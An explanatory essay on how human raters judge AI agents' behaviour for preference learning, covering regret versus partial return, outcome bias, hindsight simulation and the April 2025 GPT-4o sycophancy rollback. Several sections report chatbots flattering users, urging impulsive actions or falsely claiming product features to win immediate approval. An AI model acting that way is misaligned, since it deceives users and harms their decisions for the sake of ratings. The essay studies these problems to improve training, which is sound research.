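Marklund and Van Roy proposed a measure that adds the value of the final situation to the rewards but doesn't subtract the value of the starting one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls this *bootstrapped return*. If two clips begin in the same situation, it ranks them in the same order as change in expected return does, but it favours agents that had a good start. Suppose one agent begins with prospects worth 100 and makes mistakes that reduce their value to 70, while another begins with prospects worth 20 and makes no mistakes. If neither receives any reward during the clip, their bootstrapped returns are 70 and 20, so the first agent ranks higher despite its mistakes. A designer can avoid this problem by pairing clips that begin in the same situation.

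If raters consider what could happen after a clip ends, a reward model trained as if they judged only what happens in the clip can learn the wrong reward. For example, raters may prefer clips in which a robot ends up holding a key because the robot can now open a door. The reward model may then learn that holding a key is good in itself, and the robot may keep the key and ignore the door.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that solve problems in steps. People judge a half-finished solution by where it seems to be going, even though it may not have earned any reward yet, so the paper proposes training on regret. *SP3O* (2026) uses a formula that falls between partial return and regret. It accounts for what is likely to follow a clip, but according to the paper, the full regret model assumes too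 much about raters.

That concern is reasonable, because a rater judging by regret has to know what the best decision was, which is hard in any field where they aren't an expert. Training on regret also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to keep estimating the best possible behaviour as its estimate of the rewards changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a newer method, contrastive preference learning, that avoids this step by learning the agent's behaviour directly from the comparisons.

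### What perfect answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what a developer could learn from ideal raters who followed one of these measures and compared every possible pair of clips of a given length as often as necessary. They proved that if the raters judge by regret, their answers are always enough to work out the best behaviour. Clips without mistakes have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show the right action in every situation. If the raters judge by partial return, even unlimited answers may not be enough in three cases.

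#### How much the future counts

One case is when each clip contains a single step. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, $\gamma$, to set how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size, so the partial return of a clip becomes

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the clip has only one step, this is just $r_0$, and $\gamma$ has disappeared.

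Suppose an agent can take one point now or wait two steps for three points. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 and the agent should wait. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.75 and the agent should take the point. But a rater who compares single steps by partial return will say in both cases that three points are better than one and one is better than none, so these answers don't show whether the agent should wait.

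In this example, three-step clips would let the rater see which choice is better by comparing one point now with three points at the end. A rater who judged by regret could tell from single steps, because taking the point is a mistake if waiting is worth more.

This matters for chatbots because developers have usually trained them on judgments of single replies, each of which counts as one step. If raters judge only what a reply achieves immediately, the developer has to decide separately how much later turns should count. This isn't a problem if the developer already knows the right discount factor.

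#### When a task should end

Another problem arises when the agent can affect how long a task lasts. For example, an agent in a maze might lose one point for each step until it finds the exit. If it gained one point per step instead, the partial return of every three-step clip would rise by six, so the differences between clips wouldn't change, and neither would the raters' answers. But an agent trained on the new rewards would never leave the maze, because it would earn a point for every step it stayed.

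The remedy is to include pairs in which one clip ends early. If each step costs a point, a clip that reaches the exit after one step scores −1 and a three-step clip scores −3. If each step earns a point, they score 1 and 3, so the rater's preference reverses. Knox and colleagues collected additional pairs of this kind from people to help the partial-return method. Without these pairs, the method produced an agent that did worse than one moving at random. With all the pairs and large training sets, the partial-return and regret methods both produced nearly perfect agents. With smaller sets, the regret method succeeded more often.

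#### How bad a bad result is

In the last case, raters never make errors, but their answers still give only the order of the results, not how far apart they are. In the folder example, an error-free rater who judges by results will rank skipping the check and losing nothing above checking, and checking above losing the work. The ranking would be the same if the lost work took 10 minutes to redo instead of 100. But then skipping the check would lose half a minute on average, less than the minute it takes to check, so the agent should skip it.

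Some inconsistency helps if raters make more errors on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, because the share of errors then shows how large each difference is. Asking raters which decision was better would also solve the problem, because their answer would change with the size of the loss. But this works only if their judgment of a decision doesn't depend on luck.

### Outcome bias

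People often judge the same decision as better when it happens to turn out well. The classic demonstration of this *outcome bias* is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), in which 20 students read descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

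The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 differently depending on how the gamble would have turned out, at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

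Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take results into account. Seven said no but still showed the bias, as did all four who said they hadn't considered the results.

The original experiment was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated its heart operation case with 692 people and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one version of the case, so nobody could compare the two and try to be consistent.

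| Who decided | Patient survived | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These participants also understood their task differently. When asked whether they should take the result into account, they averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Among the 44 who thought they shouldn't, the average rating was still 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. A designer's instructions, however clear, can therefore help only with raters who use the result because they believe they should, not with those who use it despite believing they shouldn't.

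The replication used a single story, but the effect is not confined to surgery. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a large effect among 46 people who judged parents' decisions, with the effect present in all four dilemmas tested.

#### Luck in football

Professionals who judge performance also reward luck. In football, a tiny difference decides whether a shot that hits the goalpost bounces into the net or back onto the pitch. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots off the post that went in with shots from similar positions that didn't. In an article for The Conversation, they put the number of shots at more than 13,000.

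According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), the two groups of players performed equally well on average, but those who scored got higher ratings from journalists and fans and more playing time in the next match. The higher ratings may be defensible, since a goal helps the team however it went in. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a lucky bounce is almost no help in predicting how someone will play next week.

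*Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments showing that people underestimate chance, so they give skill and effort too much credit for success and too much blame for failure.

#### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey point out that using the result is sometimes reasonable, because a judge can learn from it something about what the decision-maker knew or did. Suppose a rater can't see whether the coding agent checked the folder, and half of all agents do. If the work is lost, the agent certainly didn't check. If nothing is lost, the rater learns very little. The probability that the agent didn't check falls only from 50% to 49%, because agents that don't check usually lose nothing.

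If the clip shows the agent skipping the check, the rater doesn't need the result to judge the decision. Showing more of the process therefore makes the result less relevant, but the experiments suggest raters will still use it.

Outcome bias is also a reason to doubt that people judge by regret. In the folder example, both careless clips have a regret of four, yet raters would almost certainly judge the agent that lost the work more harshly. The delivery game couldn't show this because it involved no luck.

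### Changing the standard raters use

A developer can look for a formula that describes how raters already judge, or try to influence raters to judge by a chosen formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery game. In different experiments, they showed people the underlying numbers, trained them to use a particular measure, or changed only the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the clip that scored higher on the target measure.

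| Intervention | Target measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
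| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people numbers had a large effect on their judgments, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. One group saw each path's score so far, and another saw its "opportunity cost", the researchers' plain name for regret. This can't work in ordinary training, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards and wouldn't need raters. But the effect shows that the standard people apply is fairly easy to influence.

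In training, people learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. The final question also changed to match that measure, for instance to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results reflect both the training and the wording.

Better agreement with the formula didn't always lead to a better agent. When the researchers trained people to use partial return and then used partial return to learn from their answers, the results in the same game were worse than with untrained people's answers. They attribute this to the gaps in what partial return can reveal. If raters ignore everything outside the clip, the reward model can't learn about those things from their answers.

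#### Training and a new game

Only the training for partial return carried over to the spaceship game. People who had learned to judge by regret did no better there than people without training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue made the regret training less effective. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people trained in partial return. They rated their ability to work out the measure at 4.6, compared with 6.0. But they agreed more with the standard they were taught (6.6 against 4.8), so they don't seem to have rejected it. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, since untrained people's answers already matched regret 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that teaching people to judge regret by intuition might work better than making them calculate it.

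A developer who trains raters on a simple task should therefore test them again on the real one. In this case, the skill that didn't carry over required raters to think about what the agent could have done instead.

#### Changing only the question

Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on agreement with regret.

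The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. Here the question about decision-making produced slightly lower agreement with regret than the neutral question did, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers intended another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to be about the van's prospects. It raised agreement with change in expected return only slightly and, by the loss measure, unexpectedly moved answers significantly closer to regret. So it is risky to assume that raters will understand a question as its author does.

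All but the first of these experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated those answers as independent, so the results are less certain than they look. The researchers also excluded many people for failing the comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the main experiment on questions. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

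### Asking about the decision, the result or the situation

A designer should decide whether the query is about rewards, decisions or outcomes, and prepare the question and the clip to match. The wordings below are suggestions based on this research, and nobody has tested them in this form.

| What the developer wants to know | Question | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision good? | "Given what each agent knew, which made the better choice?" | What the agent knew and what it did, but not how it turned out |
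| Was the result good? | "Looking only at what happened in these clips, which result is better?" | The whole result, with an independent check if it isn't visible |
| Did the agent end up in a good position? | "If you had to take over now, which would you rather continue from?" | Two clips that begin in the same situation, and the state of the task at the end |

When raters judge decisions, what they see probably matters more than how the question is worded, because a result they haven't seen can't influence them. But hiding the result also removes evidence about things the clip doesn't show, such as a check the agent made earlier, so the designer should provide that information separately.

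Raters can judge results only if the clip includes them. Asking about the result of financial advice makes little sense if the user won't act on it for a month. The question about position covers some of what is missing, but it depends on how well the rater can predict what comes next. An experienced programmer can tell whether a half-finished program is worth continuing, while a beginner comparing two may prefer the one with more code.

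The question raters answer also has to match the training method. Answers about results best fit a reward model that adds up the rewards within each clip, provided that some pairs include a clip that ends early. Answers about decisions fit a method based on regret. Using them in the standard method, which adds up rewards, would treat a good decision as if it were a reward.

A developer can also collect both kinds of answer separately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that one kind can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while the other shows that buying the ticket was a poor choice. For the coding agent, a rater could watch until just before the folder disappears and judge the decision, then watch the rest and judge the result. That way, the rater commits to an answer about the decision before learning whether the agent was lucky.

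## Approval in the moment and effects that appear later

People often rate a chatbot's reply within seconds, but its advice may take weeks to help or harm anyone. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague can say immediately whether the answer reads well, but whether it was worth following depends partly on what the colleague does next. This delay matters because the replies people like straight away aren't always the ones that help them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that users had liked in testing.

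### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The release finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

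OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

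An invented example shows how a small increase in the weight given to users' clicks might make the total reward favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.6 lower on clicks. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same amount.

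Before release, the company's standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, where some users get the new model while the rest keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

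This is good evidence that users' approval in a small test can fail to reveal a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its accounts don't separate their effects. The fault appeared within two days of wide use, so a test for flattery might have caught it without long-term follow-up.

### Rating a reply after seeing its consequences

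Raters who score advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem as two averages of the same benefit $U$:

$$V_{\text{now}} = E_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = E_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, $b$ is what the user believes about it after reading the reply, and $w$ is what a separate simulator predicts. A chatbot can raise the first average by changing $b$, without helping the user.

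Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale is 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A chatbot claims that one of the televisions is 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true. Just after the conversation, the shopper expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but it is actually worth −1. An honest reply leads to no purchase, which is worth 0 at either time. The shopper would therefore rate the false reply 0.8 higher than the honest one if asked immediately, but 1 lower if asked after finding out that the television isn't 8K.

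Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the judgment until after a simulated outcome. A chatbot that can see a table of prices and features answers questions from a simulated customer who can't see it. The customer picks one of three products or none, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the product has the feature they needed. A judge then compares two of these interactions, including their outcomes, and chooses the better one. The chatbot trains on those choices in the usual way.

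The judge was also a language model, so the training used no human ratings. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. When the judge answered before seeing the consequences, simulated customers in the shopping task became steadily more satisfied while their actual benefit fell below zero. When the judge answered after seeing them, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

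The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Every participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
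|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the benefit.)

The ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05 standard deviations before the result and by 0.79 afterwards. Immediate ratings correlated with actual benefit for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other. So a developer who finds that ratings match benefits in one version can't assume they still will after training the next version on those ratings.

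The study was an easy case for hindsight because the result was a plain fact that participants learned within minutes. They were also shopping to meet an assigned requirement rather than a need of their own.

#### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even with an inaccurate simulator. If the simulator doesn't read the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing from false promises.

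But the chatbot's advice still affects which action the user takes, and the simulator may be wrong about how that action turns out. Suppose an apology mends 70% of quarrels and a confrontation mends 40%, but the simulator predicts 50% and 60%. A chatbot trained on those predictions will learn to recommend confrontation, and simulating more quarrels will reinforce the mistake. Simulating a quarrel would require predicting how people behave, whereas in the shop the simulator mainly had to check a feature against a table. The researchers accept that complex situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulation.

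### Flattering advice

People can approve of personal advice that makes them less likely to put things right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on seven-point scales.

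| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

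The effects were smaller for real conflicts, which are closer to ordinary use. The researchers took their measurements straight after the reply or conversation, so they found changed intentions but not damaged friendships. They compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a neutral version, because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict.

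### Days and weeks of use

A longer trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or didn't use a chatbot. Across the sessions, people who used the flattering version felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one.

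However, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent with others, in how well people felt understood by those around them, or in intellectual humility.

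People felt good after each session, but the researchers could detect no wider benefit, and social satisfaction may have fallen slightly. The second finding is less certain because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the main outcomes. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions, though dropout was similar across the groups.

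Opinions of a chatbot can also change with familiarity alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point by the fifth day, and feelings of closeness rose by 0.15 points per session. These increases equal 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations per session. Ratings rose about as fast in a group whose chatbot kept no memory of earlier days, so the chatbot's memory of its users can't explain the increase.

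Ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change, so people were not simply becoming more generous on every question. When a developer compares a new model with one that raters have used for a week, the difference in ratings may reflect familiarity, at least for competence and usefulness.

First impressions can also be too harsh. Two of the three groups had chatbots instructed to personalise their advice. After the first session, these participants were less inclined to take the advice than the third group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. In the group whose chatbot used a questionnaire they had filled in, the gap then shrank by about 0.05 points per session. Roughly half of it had gone by the fifth day, so a one-day test would have exaggerated the drawback.

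After the five days, participants in two of the groups were also less comfortable asking other people for advice than at the start. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused this.

### After people have acted on the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, came closest to measuring whether advice helps. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships, or about their hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

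Following it did not make them better off than the hobby group. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combination of ten questionnaires about mood and well-being. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

People's own accounts were more favourable. On a five-point scale, those who had followed the advice agreed about one point more strongly than those who hadn't that it had made them feel better. But the gap was just as large in the group that had only talked about hobbies and received suggestions about those. Without this comparison group, a developer would have wrongly concluded that the advice on personal problems had a special benefit.

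The trial covered one short conversation, and participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. General well-being is also a demanding measure, because someone could get a useful tip about a job application without being measurably happier three weeks later.

Feedback from ordinary users fits the idea that approval can fall once people have acted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for those in which the chatbot might lead someone to a false belief, make a moral judgment for them or take over a personal decision. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, but the rate was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's decision or adopted its moral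 judgment. In those cases, users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message that the chatbot had written.

The exception was users who appeared to have accepted something untrue. Their approval stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't found out. Waiting longer before asking for a rating won't help if the user still believes the false claim.

This evidence is observational. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The regret and the thumbs-down also come from the same conversation, so they may record the same complaint twice.

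Users' clicks don't necessarily carry over into training either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of behaviour, they took up to 32 replies and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of problematic replies, so selecting by score didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies or correct the behaviour.

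### What people can judge straight away

Immediate ratings are still reasonable evidence of whether a reply is confusing, unpleasant or awkward to use, because a reader knows this at once and no later event will change it.

Some of the data suggest that people can tell comfort from information when a question separates the two. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' smaller experiments, 391 people rated a chatbot after a single conversation. They rated the flattering version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (0.73), but not for practical information (0.07, not significant). In another, 500 people tried three versions, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the version they most wanted to continue with. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice had given the most useful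 advice.

People can also report their own plans. In the British trial, people who said after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to have followed it weeks later.

Broad questions produce less reliable judgments. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of some replies as well as their content. Flattering content raised ratings of quality by 9 to 15% across the experiments, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect compared with a machine-like one. A rating of overall quality may therefore depend more on whether the reply agrees with the reader than on how pleasantly it is written. Participants also often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so asking directly about fairness wouldn't have exposed the problem.

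None of these results is specifically about clarity. The reason to trust immediate judgments of clarity is that readers know when they are confused. But they can also think they have understood a reply when they haven't, and asking them what it recommends is a quick way to check.

### Three ways to find out more

With **delayed questions**, researchers ask the same people again once they have had time to act. The main drawback is the wait, and the main bias comes from people who don't answer. Suppose advice worked for 700 out of 1,000 users. If 60% of them answer a later survey, but only 20% of the others do because many have stopped using the product, the survey will show a success rate of 420 / 480, or 88%, instead of 70%. A paid trial can keep 95% of its participants, but ordinary users have less reason to reply. Those who reply are also prone to outcome bias, and their answers depend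 on how they remember the conversation. A comparison group is also essential, as the hobby results show.

**Following real outcomes** avoids relying on people's opinions. A shop can see whether a customer returned a product, and a software company can check whether a program still works a month later. But outcomes also depend on many things besides the advice, so small effects are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

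$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.20, like the one in social satisfaction, requires about 400 people per group, while detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 6,400. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

If developers rely on an outcome they already record, such as whether people come back, they could reward the wrong behaviour. In the experiments on flattering advice, people who had received flattery were about 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again.

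**Expert checks** can happen before release, and experts may notice what users miss, as OpenAI's testers partly did. They take skilled people's time, and an expert reading a conversation knows little about the user's life beyond what it contains. Experts can also rule out harm without showing any benefit. In the British trial, licensed professionals graded sample replies for harmful advice, and the researchers trained a model on these grades to screen the conversations. After reviewing the flagged replies, they judged fewer than one in 1,000 potentially harmful. Yet the advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

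Experts may share some of users' preferences. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies in which a total of 210 experts compared advice from online forums and language models. They ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The rankings alone don't show whether GPT-4o's advice was better or whether the experts liked it partly because it was more agreeable.

Following every user would cost too much for most products, so a developer can collect immediate ratings from many people and follow a random sample of them long enough to see whether the advice helped. If high ratings go along with good outcomes in that sample, the ratings are useful for that version of the model. The developer has to repeat the check after each round of training, because in the shopping study the link between ratings and benefit was missing for the chatbot trained on immediate approval.

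## How people rate a whole trajectory: peaks, endings and length

Raters who see a whole trajectory still have to reduce it to a single answer. According to the *peak-end rule*, people rate a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by adding up every moment. They also tend to give little weight to how long the experience lasted, which is called *duration neglect*. Most of the evidence comes from people judging their own pain or pleasure, so it may apply less well to judging AI agents.

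### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it involved more pain in total.

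The milder ending seems to explain the choice. The students used a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14 during each trial. Seventeen of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. The dial might have drawn attention to the ending, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people (67%) chose the long trial, which is compatible with a true share between 55% and 77%.

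On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but these judgments correlated only weakly with their choice (0.16). Telling raters how long each run lasted may therefore not be enough to make them take duration into account.

### Penguins and amputations

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, tested the same idea with films. They showed 32 students pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and disturbing ones, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about half a minute and another about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and afterwards marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a line. The table shows how well different measures predicted that final mark.

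| Measure | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Most intense moment | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Last ten seconds | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Both combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length, with peak and ending held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

(These are averages of correlations calculated separately for each student, over six films.)

Viewers did rate the longer versions of the unpleasant films worse, but apparently only because they felt worse as the films went on. A pleasant film could even score lower when it was longer. The long version of a film of waves scored 45 out of 100 and the short one 51, although viewers' average feelings stayed positive throughout both.

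The study provides little evidence on whether the peak or the ending matters more in an unpleasant film, because the two correlated at 0.91. A student who reacted only to the worst moment would look much like one who reacted to both.

### Is it the peak and the end, or just the average?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this line of research. Peak-end scores correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). By the formula used earlier for pairs, a peak-end score would put two experiences in the same order as people's evaluations about 70% of the time. Duration had essentially no effect on those evaluations.

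But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score did. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaks and endings play a special role, because someone who averaged every moment would also ignore length.

Group data can hide this difference. In the first demonstration of duration neglect, Varey and Kahneman had people judge someone else's discomfort from a list of numbers, one for every five minutes. People judged 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second list has the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, repeated the task with 113 students and identified the method that best described each student's judgments. Some students saw plain lists, some saw lists with blank spaces up to 50 minutes, and others saw bar charts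 with a fixed 50-minute axis.

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak-end | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with blank spaces | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Bar chart, fixed axis | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

For the plain lists, three times as many students used a simple average as used peaks and endings. The group's average ratings alone would not show this difference, because they correlated almost equally with the simple average (0.87) and the peak-end score (0.84). Without the 19% of students who used peaks and endings, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.63.

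Ratings depended more on duration when episodes were shown as bar charts than as lists. With either kind of list, average ratings rose only from 45 to 48 out of 100 as episodes grew from 15 to 35 minutes, although total discomfort more than doubled. With the charts, ratings rose clearly with each increase in length. In a second experiment, Liersch and McKenzie cut off each chart where the episode ended, and students again partly neglected duration. The students seem to have judged how much of the picture the bars filled. A display that stretches every agent's run to the full width of the screen could hide the run's length in the same way.

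### When people do take length into account

People don't always neglect duration. In a 2000 study, Schreiber and Kahneman played people unpleasant sounds of different lengths and loudness. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) reports that length added to the unpleasantness. But following a loud sound with a quieter one improved the rating, so people could take length into account and still make the cold-water mistake.

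People may also rate mixed experiences differently. In a study Li and Lapate presented in a conference poster, 60 students watched sequences of four to seven very short clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. Their overall ratings showed a peak-end effect but no duration neglect, and the ending counted for more in longer sequences. Most AI agent runs also mix good and bad steps.

*Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore length when they judge something in isolation because they have nothing to compare it with. Length should matter more for familiar things, since people already know how long those usually take. If this is right, an experienced programmer would notice that a coding agent spent three hours on a ten-minute job, while a beginner might not. Kahneman and colleagues also expected duration to matter when an experience is much longer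 or shorter than people anticipate.

Cockburn and colleagues mention an experiment with sequences of payments in which peak-end effects appeared only when people were also doing a distracting task. Tired or hurried raters may rely more on peaks and endings than careful raters do.

Raters are sometimes right to ignore length. More minutes of the same pain are worse, but an agent that completes a task in ten steps doesn't deserve twice the credit of one that needs five. Endings can also deserve extra weight. The last step may be enough to show whether a booking went through, for example. Before correcting raters, the designer has to decide whether the quality being rated adds up over time, as errors and waiting do, or depends on how the run ends.

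### Judging someone else's run

There is much less evidence about people who rate an agent they watched than about people who rate their own pain or pleasure. The number-list experiments are one source, but their participants never watched anything happen.

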